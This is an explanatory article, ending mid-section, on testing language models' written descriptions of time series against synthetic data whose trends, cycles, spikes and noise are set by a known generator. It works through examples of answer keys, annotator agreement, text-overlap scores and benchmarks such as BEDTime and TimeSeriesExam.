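# Testing model descriptions of time series on synthetic data with known features, and what such tests can show

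## Describing a time series in words, and why the description is hard to check

A time series is a sequence of numbers in time order, such as a newborn's heart rate every two seconds or a share price every Monday. People who work with such data often want a sentence rather than the numbers, like "the price climbed until spring and then fell". Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write such sentences, but they can also write false ones, so researchers test them. Testing is hard because a share price doesn't come with a correct description to compare against the model's. One way around this is to create the series. A researcher chooses a slope, a cycle length or the position of a jump, and a program called the generator produces numbers from those choices with some randomness added. The researcher then checks whether the model's description matches the choices.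 Series made this way are called generated, or synthetic, while series measured in the world are called recorded.

### What there is to describe

Take these twelve numbers:

10, 12, 15, 13, 12, 14, 17, 15, 14, 16, 19, 17

On a plot, the numbers form a rising zigzag. From the fifth number on, each value is 2 higher than the one four steps before it, and there are peaks at steps 3, 7 and 11. "It rises, and it peaks every four steps" is a decent description. It names two features, where a feature is any property of a series that can be named. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Time Series Feature Understanding* (Fons, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) lists features for testing language models, and the definitions in the table follow that paper, except for noise.

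| Feature | Meaning | In the twelve numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | The general direction over a long stretch, up or down | Upward, by 2 every four steps |
| Seasonality | A pattern that repeats at regular intervals | A peak every four steps |
| Noise | Random variation with no pattern of its own | None; a random number between −1 and 1 added to each value would supply some |
| Volatility | How widely the values vary over time, often measured by the standard deviation | Steady: within each group of four, the highest and lowest values differ by 5 |
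| Anomaly | A value far from the expected pattern | None; a 40 in place of the 17 at step 7 would be a spike |
| Structural break | An abrupt, lasting change in how the series behaves | None; if every value from step 9 on were 14, trend and cycle would both have stopped |
| Stationarity | Mean, variance and similar properties stay the same over time | Absent: the first four values average 12.5, the last four 16.5 |

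Some categories of features overlap, as Fons and colleagues acknowledge. They classify a level shift, a sudden and lasting change in the average, as an anomaly, but they also generate shifts in the mean as a type of structural break. Textbook usage differs too. Hyndman, in *Forecasting in R*, uses "seasonal" for patterns tied to the calendar and "cyclic" for rises and falls without a fixed period, while Fons and colleagues put both under one heading. A model can therefore be marked wrong for following a different naming convention.

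### The task and the models

Describing a time series in words is usually called time series captioning. Trabelsi and Cao (2025), in *Time Series Language Model for Descriptive Caption Generation*, define it as producing a text that captures "the essential patterns, trends, or events" in a series of numbers. The definition does not specify which patterns are essential. Captions in existing datasets can be very short. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) gives "Steady increase throughout" and "Troughs near the beginning" as typical of one collection.

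*BEDTime* (Sen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a way of marking them. It includes three forms of the description task. In recognition, the model gets a series and a description and answers true or false. In differentiation, it picks the right description out of four. In generation, it writes its own. A program can mark the first two, though guessing alone scores about 50% on recognition and 25% on differentiation. Generation is closest to what a user wants, but it is by far the hardest to mark.

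Written descriptions of time series can be useful in practice. Sen and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Law and others in which staff of a neonatal intensive care unit chose better treatments when they saw written descriptions of the babies' measurements. Trabelsi and Cao point out that people can't feasibly annotate very large numbers of series, but a model could.

Researchers test three kinds of model, and the difference lies in how the numbers get in.

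A text-only language model receives the series as a string of characters, usually the values separated by commas. Software splits this string into tokens, the chunks of text that the model processes. Fons and colleagues note that a common splitting method can break a number into pieces that do not line up with its digits, whereas Llama 2, an open model from Meta, uses a separate token for each digit. Either way, the model has to infer the shape of the curve from a long list of tokens.

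A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, receives the time series as a line plot. The plot shows the shape of the series, but exact values are harder to recover because reading them depends on the axis labels and the image resolution.

A time-series language model has an added component that takes in the raw numbers directly. *ChatTS* (2024), for example, handles a series as a separate type of input, much as a vision-language model handles an image. In Trabelsi and Cao's model, a small neural network compresses the series into a shorter list of vectors, and a further layer maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives these vectors together with a text version of the series, in which tags mark the start, middle and end.

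One system can appear under two of these headings. Sen and colleagues ran GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on comma-separated values and separately on plots. *CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025) puts the numbers and the plot in the same prompt. A model's score is therefore incomplete without the input format.

### Why a recorded series has no exact answer

Two people shown the twelve numbers may describe them differently. One may write "goes up" and the other "peaks every four steps", and both would be right. For *Truth-Conditional Captioning of Time Series Data* (2021), Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick had three paid annotators caption each of 1,900 short stretches of stock prices, in at most nine words so that each caption would cover one pattern. The data contain many such differences. When the researchers sorted a sample of captions by hand, 48% concerned rises or falls, 20% high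 and low points, 12% how flat or irregular the line was, and 10% a comparison of start and end. If a model describes the peak and the stored caption describes the rise, we can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the model made a mistake.

People should agree more when the question is narrower. Several groups have tried this with change points, the positions at which a series abruptly starts to behave differently. For *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (van den Burg and Williams, 2020), five data scientists or machine-learning researchers marked the change points in each of 37 recorded series. The plots carried no dates, values or names, so nobody could mark a drop just because they remembered the financial crisis. Agreement was high, with a median F1 score of about 0.9 for one annotator against the other four, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of an annotator's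 marks that the others confirm with the share of the others' marks that the annotator also found. The measure is generous here because a mark counts as confirmed if any one of the other four put a mark within five steps of it. There were exceptions, such as the series labelled *lga_passengers*, on which four annotators largely agreed on where the changes were but the fifth saw none.

Nobody can prove that fifth annotator wrong. But the same study also included five generated series, which Van den Burg and Williams mixed in with the recorded ones without telling the annotators. Two of the five annotators saw no change in one of these series, which had a repeating cycle. The researchers could say that those two were wrong, and where the change was, because they had put it there.

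Two studies looked at software performance measurements, in which engineers search for the moment a program became slower or faster. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026) reports agreement scores above 0.8 on 74% of the series, but counting only change points marked by at least two annotators reduced the number of distinct change points by 43.5%, to 3,286. In *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026), annotators were unsure, or found it impossible to tell changes from noise, in 30.3% of cases. The Mozilla researchers argue that disagreement mostly reflects difficult series rather than unreliable people, and the strong link they found between difficulty and disagreement supports this. Human labels are thus quite good for plain changes but weakest on the difficult cases,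 which a test also needs in order to separate good models from very good ones.

Even a question about the trend alone can have more than one answer that fits the data. The twelve numbers are the exact sum of a straight line, which starts at 10 and gains 0.5 per step, and a cycle that adds 0, 1.5, 4 and 1.5 in turn. They are also the exact sum of a staircase, which stays at 10 for four steps, at 12 for the next four and at 14 for the last four, and a cycle that adds 0, 2, 5 and 3. The trend could therefore be described as a steady rise or as two sudden jumps between level stretches. If the numbers came from a shop's till, the fit would give no reason to prefer either description.

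Economists have the same problem with real data. *Consideration of Trends in Time Series* (de Villiers, 2011) reports that analysts looking at the same series commonly agree that it has a trend, yet the major econometrics texts contain no generally accepted definition of one. *On a Definition of Trend* (Silva Lopes, 2025) still finds no precise and widely accepted definition. According to the paper, one of the main reasons is that there are two very different models of trend. MATILDA's *Deterministic versus stochastic trends*, a teaching page from Utrecht University, explains the two standard models. A deterministic trend follows a fixed path, such as a straight line, with noise around it. A stochastic trend builds up from random steps, each starting where the last one ended, so a long climb can arise by chance. The two may look alike on a plot. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Trend Determination*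 similarly warns climate researchers that purely random series contain long stretches that could be mistaken for a trend.

*On the trend, detrending, and variability of nonlinear and nonstationary time series* (Wu, Huang and colleagues) defines the trend as a curve that changes direction at most once within a given span of data. This definition is workable, but it makes the trend depend on the span. For example, a ten-year rise can be the trend in a ten-year record but part of a cycle in a forty-year record.

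An easy way to score captions despite these difficulties is to count the words that the model's caption shares with a stored human caption. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts shared runs of words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both captions in the same order, doubles its length and divides by the total number of words in the two captions. Suppose the stored caption is "rises steadily until the end". The false caption "falls steadily until the end" shares four words in order and scores 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.8, while the true caption "climbs throughout" shares no words and scores 0.

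That example is contrived, but text scores can also miss errors in real captions. Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick compared their 2021 model with a standard neural network of the time on their stock-price data. Both models scored 0.35 on BLEU, counting runs of up to three words, and 0.50 on ROUGE-L. But human judges found 88.4% of the 2021 model's captions correct and only 65.5% of the standard network's. BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare words by meaning instead of spelling, gave the less accurate model the higher score, 0.61 to 0.57. Zhou and colleagues call the standard text scores "number-blind" because a caption with wrong values can still score high on BLEU. *Continuity and Ordinality Matter* (2026) still grades descriptions of series with BLEU and ROUGE-L, alongside measures of similarity in meaning.

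### Where the idea of known truth comes from

Statisticians had to test methods without knowing the true answer long before language models were asked to describe graphs, and they do it with simulation studies. Morris, White and Crowther explain in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2019) that the researcher creates the data by pseudo-random sampling and so knows some "truth" about them. To check a method for estimating slopes, for example, a researcher can generate a thousand noisy datasets with a slope of 0.5 and run the method on each. If the estimates average 0.6, the method is biased. With recorded data, the same error would go unnoticed because the true slope is unknown. The practice is routine. Morris and colleagues found that 199 of the 264 research articles in the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine* included at least one simulation study.

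*Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* likens simulation to a controlled experiment and a test on a real dataset to a case study. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* compares simulation to laboratory and animal research, as opposed to trials on patients, and cautions that even the best simulations leave doubt about how a method performs in the far more complex real world. Van den Burg and Williams object that researchers who propose new change-point methods often devise their own simulated data, which gives an unfair advantage to any method whose assumptions match those data.

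In their work on captioning, Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick used a small collection of generated series alongside stock prices to study their model under more controlled conditions. Fons and colleagues later generated ten datasets from their list of features and tested general-purpose models such as GPT-4 on them. Sen and colleagues compared 17 models on BEDTime, which combines generated and recorded series from five existing datasets. They presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

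## Why a known generator gives exact answers

The twelve numbers beginning 10, 12, 15, 13 fit a straight-line trend and a staircase equally well. But if a program produced them from one of these formulas, anyone can read its code to see which. Many other questions about a generated series can be answered the same way, provided that the researcher keeps a record of what went into it.

### Adding up the parts

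The usual recipe is to make each feature separately and add the results:

value = trend + cycle + event + noise

The following series has all four parts and runs for 60 steps, from t = 1 to t = 60:

y_t = 100 + 0.5t + 8 sin(2πt/12) + spike_t + noise_t

The trend, 100 + 0.5t, rises by half a unit per step. The sine term rises to 8 and falls to −8 once every twelve steps. The spike term is 25 at t = 40 and 0 everywhere else. The noise is a random number drawn at each step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so about two thirds of the draws lie between −2 and 2. If the steps are months, the series could be five years of sales in a small shop with one very good month.

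*MMTS-BENCH* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about time series, adds trend, cycle and noise in this way to make its synthetic series. It multiplies each part by a random weight, and the three weights sum to one, so some series are dominated by the trend and others contain little besides noise.

A multiplicative generator multiplies the parts instead, so the height of the cycle is a fixed percentage of the trend. With (100 + 0.5t) × (1 + 0.08 sin(2πt/12)), the cycle adds 8.1 at its first peak, at step 3, and 10.0 at its last, at step 51. A concatenated series joins stretches from different formulas end to end, for example a twelve-step cycle up to t = 30 and a six-step cycle after that. Yin and colleagues join two stretches with different statistical properties to test whether a model can handle the change.

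How a series combines its components affects which statements about it are true. "The cycle swings by 16" is true throughout the additive series but not the multiplicative one, where the swing grows. "The period is 12" is true only for the first half of the concatenated series.

### The answer key

In this example, the generating parameters θ are the starting level 100, the slope 0.5, the cycle's height 8 and period 12, the spike's size 25 and position 40, the noise level 2 and the length 60. The series is y = g(θ, ε), where g is the generator and ε stands for the random draws. The answer key K is the set of statements that a benchmark counts as correct. In the simplest case, it depends only on the parameters, K = k(θ), so a program can write it before generating the series.

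For the 60-step series, the key looks like this:

| Statement | Parameters needed | Working |
|---|---|---|
| The trend is upward | Slope | 0.5 is greater than 0 |
| The trend gains 29.5 from the first point to the last | Slope, length | 0.5 × (60 − 1) |
| The cycle repeats every 12 steps | Period | Given |
| There are five full cycles | Length, period | 60 / 12 |
| The cycle swings by 16 from trough to peak | Height | 8 − (−8) |
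| There is an upward spike at step 40 | Spike size, position | 25 is greater than 0 |

The swing needs checking because a series with values only at whole steps can miss the peaks and troughs of a sine wave. Here the peaks fall exactly on steps 3, 15, 27, 39 and 51 and the troughs on steps 9, 21, 33, 45 and 57, so 16 is right. With a period of 10, the highest value of the cycle at any whole step would be 7.6, and the swing would be 15.2.

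The answer key also depends on cut-offs. For example, someone must decide whether a slope of 0.001 counts as an upward trend or a flat series. Yin and colleagues record the strength of each cycle as a number, which lets them ask whether seasonality is weak, medium or strong, but only after someone has set the boundaries between those levels. The key is exact once the cut-offs are set, though a critic can still dispute them.

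A program can also turn the parameters into sentences. For the synthetic data in *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026), six randomly drawn attributes control both the numbers and the accompanying text. They include the type of trend, its direction, and the number of cycles (0, 1, 2 or 4).

This tight link between series and text is the main reason to test on synthetic data. *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series* (2024) argues that if the text is only loosely related to the series, nobody can tell whether a model failed because it reasons badly or because the test is bad. For that paper, GPT-4 wrote both a caption and a Python function to generate a matching series. This links text and series more closely than most recorded data do, but less closely than k(θ) does, because GPT-4 could make a mistake in the caption or the code.

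### Three kinds of truth

Everything in the table is a fact about the generator. The slope is 0.5 because the researcher set it to 0.5. A program can also compute facts about the realisation, the sixty numbers that one run produced, such as their maximum and its date. A third kind of answer is what a competent reader would say on seeing the plot.

Facts about the generator and facts computed from the realisation are easy to confuse. The trend rises by 29.5, but the cycle adds 4 at step 1 and nothing at step 60, so without noise the last value exceeds the first by only 25.5. Noise shifts that difference by a few units in each run. The trend's rise and the difference between the first and last values are both exact answers to "how much does the series rise?", so a benchmark question has to specify which one is meant.

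The lowest value is another example. Without noise it would be 96.5, at step 9, with 97.1 at step 8 and 98.1 at step 10. Suppose the noise at steps 8, 9 and 10 is −1.4, 0.6 and −0.3. The values are then 95.7, 97.1 and 97.8, and the minimum has moved to step 8. Step 8 comes out lower than step 9 in about 42% of runs. No one can write the step of the minimum into the answer key in advance, but a program can look it up after the run. Noise is much less likely to move the maximum, because before noise is added the series reaches about 152 at step 40, which is 18 more than at any other step.

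Zisling, Nochumsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Twice Upon a Time*, use both sources of exact answers to train a time-series language model. Their captions for generated series describe the components used to build each one, and their numerical answers are computed from the finished series. They did not need another language model to judge what was true. Fons and colleagues also give each series two texts, one naming its features and the other giving its minimum, maximum and date range.

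Questions about the numbers themselves can be answered exactly from recorded series, without a generator. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) builds its captions and answers from statistics computed on such series. It criticises the series behind ChatTS as templated rather than real, but grants that the captions are "correct by construction". A known generator adds exact answers about how the numbers were produced.

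Some generators leave part of the key to be computed anyway. The trend in Yin and colleagues' series is a random walk whose steps themselves follow a random walk:

trend at step t = sum of the first t slopes, where each slope = the previous slope + a random number

The main parameter is the size of those random numbers, which does not determine whether the trend goes up or down. The direction has to be a separate setting, or a program has to compute it from the generated trend.

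A reader's description of a series depends on judgement. Someone who sees the 60-step series might write "climbs steadily with regular ups and downs, and one outlier about two thirds of the way along". That is a good description, but it contains none of the numbers in the key. Another reader might put the swing at 18, because noise makes the highest peaks higher and the lowest troughs lower. No formula produces these descriptions, and readers differ, as van den Burg and Williams's annotators did even on a generated series. Only facts about the generator and facts computed from the realisation are exact by construction. A careful reader can still contradict the facts about the generator, for example when noise hides a cycle.

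### What control over the series makes possible

A generator can produce as many test items as anyone wants, which makes scores more precise. If a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, the standard error of that score is 2.8 percentage points, so a rival's 83% is only weak evidence that it is better. With 20,000 questions, the standard error is 0.28 points. Zisling and colleagues generated 20,640 multiple-choice questions for training with a modified copy of the generator from *TimeSeriesExam* (2024), an earlier benchmark, and a test set of that size would be no harder to make. More items reduce the role of luck, but they don't add new kinds of pattern.

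The researcher can also change one feature and keep everything else the same. For example, the researcher can generate the 60-step series again without the spike, using the same seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random draws). The two series are identical at 59 steps and differ by 25 at step 40. If a model reports a spike in the first and none in the second, the spike must have caused the difference. Counting a pair as correct only when both answers are right also exposes models that give the same answer regardless of the data. A model that answers "yes" to every question about spikes gets 50% of single questions right but no pairs.

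Nobody can do quite the same with a recorded series, since removing a spike requires knowing what the value would have been without it. But some changes, such as rescaling, work on any series. Zisling and colleagues took from an existing benchmark 2,020 questions whose answers do not depend on absolute values, and rescaled the series. A version of their model that received only line plots scored 52.7% on the originals, 58.2% when they divided all values by ten, and 49.6% when they multiplied them by ten. The correct answers were the same each time, so an ideal model's score would not have changed. Another version, which received only an image designed to look the same at any scale, was less accurate but steadier, staying between 43.4% and 44.9%.

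Even with a generator, it takes care to change only one thing at a time. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares TimesFM-3, a Google forecasting model, with classical methods on nine known processes. To test longer forecasts, the study regenerated the processes with the same seeds and extended the forecast from 12 steps to 48. One process is a curve that levels off, with its inflection point at 60% of the total length, including the forecast. For a series with 200 observed steps, the extension moved that point from about step 127 to about step 149, so the two tests differed in more than forecast length.

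When two features matter, the researcher can generate every combination of them, which statisticians call a factorial design. *LGTD* (Sophaken, Rattanakornphan and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test methods that split a series back into trend, cycle and remainder. It combined three trends (a straight line, a rise followed by a fall, and a line with abrupt breaks) with three kinds of cycle (one of fixed length, one whose length changed abruptly partway through, and one whose length drifted all the time). Each of the nine resulting datasets had 2,000 steps and noise of standard deviation 1. The table shows the average distance per step between the true cycle and the one recovered by STL, a standard method from 1990 that needs the length of the cycle as an input.

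| Trend | Fixed cycle length | Abrupt change in length | Drifting length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.32 | 10.27 | 30.59 |
| Rise, then fall | 0.38 | 10.26 | 30.59 |
| Abrupt breaks | 0.33 | 16.42 | 48.94 |

The errors in the first two rows are nearly the same, but they grow almost a hundredfold from left to right. STL therefore handles a trend that turns around but not a cycle that changes length. The bottom row is harder to interpret. Its last two errors are both 1.6 times those above them, as we would expect if the cycles in that row were 1.6 times as tall. If so, the row provides little evidence about the effect of breaks in the trend.

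STL's average error over the nine cells is 16.46, compared with 4.84 for the new method that Sophaken and colleagues propose. These averages alone do not show that STL recovers fixed-length cycles about ten times as accurately as the new method. On recorded electricity and sunspot data, Sophaken and colleagues could not calculate such errors because nobody knows the true cycle, so they checked whether the remainder still contained correlations over time. Such correlations suggest that a method has missed something, but they do not show which component it got wrong.

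The same design would work for descriptions. Three trends, three kinds of cycle and the presence or absence of a spike make 18 combinations, and a researcher could see which combinations lead to errors in a language model's captions.

Difficulty can be set by degrees as well, most simply through the noise. Engineers express the ratio of signal to noise in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 log₁₀(variance of the signal / variance of the noise)

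In the 60-step series, the cycle has a variance of 32 and the noise a variance of 4, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 8, or about 9 dB. At 0 dB, the noise would have a standard deviation of 5.7. At −10 dB, it would be 17.9, which is more than the cycle's peak-to-trough range. By lowering the ratio in steps, a researcher can find where a model stops detecting the cycle. Zisling and colleagues added noise to their 2,020 questions in this way, and their full model's accuracy fell from 66.5% without added noise to 65.4% at 20 dB, 62.4% at 10 dB and 56.6% at 0 dB.

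### The lowest possible error

A researcher who knows how a series was generated can calculate how much a method could still improve, whereas recorded data only show whether one method does better than another. *SynTSBench* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this calculation for forecasting. It divides a series into a predictable part, such as the trend and the cycle, and an unpredictable part, such as the noise. The best forecast is the future value of the predictable part plus the average of the unpredictable part.

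For step 61 of the example series, the trend is 130.5, the cycle adds 4, and the noise averages 0, so the best forecast is 134.5. If a method forecasts some other number f, its expected squared error is

E(y₆₁ − f)² = 2² + (134.5 − f)²

A better method can shrink the second term to zero, but no method can remove the first, which is the variance of the noise. The lowest possible mean squared error is therefore 4, or 0 for a series without noise. For a random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step of average zero, the best forecast is the latest value.

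Tan and colleagues trained fifteen forecasting models and compared their errors with this minimum. The minimum is 0 for both a straight line without noise and a square wave, which jumps back and forth between two levels. The lowest mean squared error among the models was about one trillionth for the line and 0.085 for the square wave. The researchers also built nine more complex series to imitate data such as retail sales and stock prices. For retail sales, the best model's error was 0.4005, which is 48% above the minimum of 0.2708. Across all nine series, the best model's excess error ranged from 6% for network traffic to 50% for website traffic.

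Part of that gap may be due to limited information rather than flaws in the models. The minimum assumes a forecaster who knows the generator completely, whereas the models received only 96 steps of history for each forecast. If a cycle is much longer than 96 steps, that history may not be enough to determine where in the cycle the series is.

Knowing the clean signal also helps to tell models apart. At −10 dB, Autoformer and TimesNet had similar errors against the noisy values (1.07 and 1.03, where the minimum was 1.00). Against the clean signal, their errors were 0.065 and 0.025, so TimesNet had recovered the pattern much better. With recorded data, only the first comparison would have been possible.

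The lowest possible error also depends on what information a model gets, which a researcher can control. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave forecasting models a random walk, for which the best forecast is to repeat the last value. They then added a copy of the series, shifted in time so that it revealed the future values. A model now had to do little more than copy those values. Yet the error of Chronos-2, a 2025 model, fell only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of repeating the last value. Its forecasts improved after further training on series with such copies, so its design did not rule out using them.

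These results are about forecasting, and none of the models had to describe anything. Forecasting step 61 well doesn't guarantee that a model can state that the period is 12, or vice versa. Descriptions have no mean squared error, so the closest equivalent to Tan and colleagues' minimum is the highest share of questions that any method could answer correctly from the series alone. Noise limits that share too. In the example series, a spike of 25 stands out from noise with a standard deviation of 2, but a spike of 3 would often be indistinguishable from the noise.

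## How the series, descriptions and questions are produced

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model can recognise a trend. They add "trend" to the list of features to cover, give it a formula, a × t + b, and set a range for each parameter. A program picks a slope of −0.4, a starting level of 104 and a length of 90 steps, and calculates the values, which fall from 103.6 to 68. It then fills in a text template for either a description ("this series has a downward linear trend") or a question ("Is a trend present in the time series?") with its answer, "yes". The program repeats this many times and also produces series without a trend, so that "yes" is not always the right answer. At the end, someone checks a sample for mistakes.

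The formula, the ranges and the question in this example come from Fons and colleagues. In other benchmarks, the program chooses the answer before it produces the series, or a language model writes the formula. These choices affect how exact the answer key is and how easily a model can guess the answers.

### Formulas and parameter ranges

Fons and colleagues built each of their datasets around one feature or a closely related group. Every series has a random length between 30 and 150 steps, and they added dates, mostly daily, to make it look more realistic. These are their recipes for single series:

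| Feature | Variants | How the generator makes them |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Linear | a × t + b, with a from 0.1 to 1 (up or down) and b from 100 to 110 |
| | Quadratic | a × t² + b × t + c, with a from 0.01 to 0.05 (up or down), b from 0 to 1 and c from 0 to 10 |
| Seasonality | Fixed cycle; cycle of varying height; cycle whose peaks drift in time; several cycles at once | One or more repeating patterns, such as a weekly cycle on top of a daily one |
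| Anomalies | One, two or three spikes in a row; temporary step; level shift; interruption; none | Random position, size and duration |
| Structural break | Shift in a parameter, such as the mean, the variance or the height of the cycle; change of regime, such as from normal to exponential noise; none | Random position |
| Volatility | Clustered; rising after losses; constant; increasing | A separate formula for each |
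| Statistical properties | Fat tails (more extreme values than in a normal distribution) or not; stationary or not | Non-stationary series have a changing mean, a changing variance, a cycle, or a trend and a cycle |

They also generated pairs of series with a chosen correlation. In some pairs one series follows the other with a delay, and in others the correlation changes partway through.

The size of a trend depends on the length of the series as well as the slope. A slope of 0.1 over 30 steps changes the value by 2.9, while a slope of 1 over 150 steps changes it by 149. For quadratic trends, the total change ranges from about 9 to about 1,270. All of these series get the label "trend", and because the formulas contain no noise, even the weakest linear trend is a perfectly straight line. Fons and colleagues say the trend data simulate financial markets, but a line that falls by 1 per step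 drops below zero after 100 to 110 steps, and a share price cannot be negative. For the quadratic trends, they adjusted the constant c to keep the values from going negative.

Volatility needs more than a curve plus noise because the size of the noise itself has to change over time. For clustered volatility, Fons and colleagues used GARCH(1,1), a standard model of financial returns (the proportional changes in a price from one step to the next):

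σ_t² = ω + α r_{t−1}² + β σ_{t−1}²

r_t = σ_t ε_t

Here r_t is the return at step t, σ_t² is its variance given the earlier steps, and ε_t is a random number drawn anew at each step, with mean 0 and, in the usual form of the model, variance 1. They set ω = 0.1, α = 0.2 and β = 0.7, so the long-run average variance is ω / (1 − α − β) = 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. Suppose the variance is at this average when an unusually large return of 3 occurs. The next variance is 0.1 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.6, so the next return will probably also be larger than usual, whether up or down. After that, the excess over 1 shrinks by a tenth per step on average, and half of it is gone in about seven steps. Large movements therefore come in clusters, although the clusters may not be visible in a series of 30 steps.

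The other three recipes for volatility are simpler. Constant volatility is a random walk plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. For increasing volatility, the standard deviation grows linearly to six times its starting value. The third recipe imitates the leverage effect, the tendency of markets to become more volatile after losses. It multiplies the volatility by 1.3 after a negative return and by 0.7 after any other, with a minimum of 0.01. According to the accompanying text, volatility returns gradually to its base level of 0.1 after positive returns, but the printed formula does not do this. One fall and one rise together multiply the volatility by 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, so over 50 steps with as many falls as rises it shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.01. If the code matches the formula, many of these series have very low volatility towards the end.

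### Writing the descriptions

One qualitative description by Fons and colleagues reports a downward quadratic trend, "commencing with higher figures and falling gradually". A quantitative one, for a daily series from 1 January to 4 May 2024, gives a monthly cycle with 5 peaks, 4 troughs and an average amplitude of 24.25. Templates make such descriptions easy to produce, but their wording can be vaguer than the parameters they describe. "Falling gradually" could also describe a straight line, whereas a downward quadratic trend falls faster and faster.

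The descriptions can then be used in multiple-choice questions. Fons and colleagues gave models a series with four descriptions and asked them to choose the closest. In one version, all four descriptions come from the same dataset and include numbers, so a model may find the right one by matching the minimum and maximum without recognising any shape. In the other, the descriptions are purely qualitative and each comes from a different dataset, but a description written for one series can also be true of another. A rising line is also non-stationary, so if the series is a rising line and the program takes "this series is non-stationary" from another dataset as a wrong option, the question has two right answers.

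SUSHI is another dataset of generated series with captions, but its captions vary in wording. Ito, Dohi and Kawaguchi (2024), in *CLaSP*, used it to train a tool that searches for series matching a written query. Each series has 2,048 points and class labels for its trend (such as "exponentially decreasing"), its periodic part (such as "sawtooth wave") and its fluctuations (such as "positive spikes"). In the captions, one square wave repeats "at regular intervals, similar to a square wave", and another has a tendency "to reverberate at regular intervals, comparable to square waves". A second sentence usually describes the noise or the spikes. The variation stops a model from relying on one stock phrase, though it makes some of the English strange. The captions don't mention what a series might measure, so a model can't use knowledge of, say, electricity demand to guess the shape.

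The synthetic part of TRUCE, the captioning data of Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick, is much simpler. Each series has 12 points and exactly one of six patterns: a rise or a fall at the beginning, middle or end. The program draws the rise or fall as a straight line over at most a third of the series, keeps the rest flat and adds a little noise. The dataset has 720 series-caption pairs.

Sources disagree about who wrote those captions. Sen and colleagues, who reuse the data in BEDTime, list "both crowdsourced and template-based descriptions". In the original paper, Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick write that they collected natural-language descriptions of the generated series, and in their ethics statement they name a crowdsourcing platform as the source of their annotations. They mention no templates in the section on how they built the dataset. People therefore wrote at least some of the captions,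 and they may have described a series incorrectly even though its generator is known. The six pattern labels give a benchmark exact answers, but using the captions as the answer key makes it also depend on the annotators.

Later accounts of a dataset can contain errors. TRUCE has 1,900 stock-price series, each with three captions in English. Ito and colleagues wrongly describe the 1,900 as a mix of synthetic and stock-price series with captions "in three natural languages".

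### Balancing the answers

Even when a test's answer key is perfect, a model can score well by guessing if one answer is right too often. Fons and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to answer "no" every time they asked whether a series was stationary. If nine out of ten series in a test were non-stationary, a model that always answered "no" would score 90%. This imbalance is easy to create by accident. The anomaly recipe has seven variants if we count "none" and each number of spikes separately. If a program drew all seven equally often, "yes" would be the right answer to "is there an anomaly?" in 86% of cases. To avoid this, the program can first draw "yes" or "no" with equal probability and then, for "yes", draw the type of anomaly. In multiple-choice questions, it should also put the right option in each position equally often.

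The positions of features within a series can also be unbalanced. Fons and colleagues tested whether models read some parts of a series less reliably than others, in one case by asking for the highest and lowest values of a random walk. A random walk tends to reach its highest value near one of its ends. By the arcsine law of probability theory, the maximum falls in the first quarter about a third of the time, in the last quarter another third, and in each of the middle quarters only a sixth. On 400 ordinary random walks, a model that reads the middle badly would therefore lose fewer points than if the maxima were spread evenly.

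The researchers corrected this with rejection sampling. The program generates a random walk, finds which quarter contains its maximum, and keeps the walk only if that quarter still needs examples. They produced 400 walks of 175 steps this way, 50 with the maximum in each quarter and 50 with the minimum in each quarter. Rejection sampling is wasteful, since the program has to generate about 300 walks to find 50 with their maximum in the second quarter, but random walks take very little computation to generate. The more serious drawback is that the selected walks are no longer typical, so accuracy on them can be used to compare quarters but does not estimate accuracy on random walks in general.

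They applied the same method to series with a single outlier. The method cannot work for series that only rise or only fall, because their highest and lowest values are always at the two ends.

### Choosing the answer before the series

*TimeSeriesExam* generates each series to fit an answer chosen in advance. It has 104 templates, each with a question, a list of options and a worked example, and every option has its own generator. In one template, the question is which cyclic pattern a series shows, and the options are a square wave, a sine wave, a sawtooth wave or none. The program picks the right option, say the sawtooth, and then runs that option's generator, which produces a random series with a sawtooth pattern. It can keep the answers balanced without discarding any series by picking each option equally often.

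The generators share 11 base patterns, including straight lines, waves, random walks and autoregressive processes, in which each value depends on the ones before it. The program can add patterns together, multiply them or join them end to end, and then insert anomalies or turn the series upside down. The finished exam has 763 questions about series of 128 steps. Some questions involve two series, for example whether one "Granger-causes" the other, meaning that its past values help to predict the other. To make such a pair, the program builds the second series from the first.

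Many of these terms are technical, so a model could detect that the mean stays the same but still fail a question because it can't interpret the word "stationary". The templates therefore include optional definitions and an optional hint about the first step of the reasoning.

Linking options to generators guarantees that the chosen option is true, but not that the others are false. For example, one template asks whether a series is likely to be a random walk. If the generator for "no" produces an autoregressive process in which each value is 0.99 times the last plus noise, the series will look almost exactly like a random walk over 128 steps. Template writers have to rule out such cases, and *TimeSeriesExam* uses templates that time-series experts helped write and check.

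### Recording exact numbers

In MMTS-Bench, Yin and colleagues use fewer templates but keep more information about each series. The synthetic part, called Base, has 700 questions from 17 templates. The series are 128 to 2,048 steps long, and the trend's amplitude before weighting ranges from 0.1 to 1,000. The noise may be normal, uniform, coarsely rounded, or a random walk.

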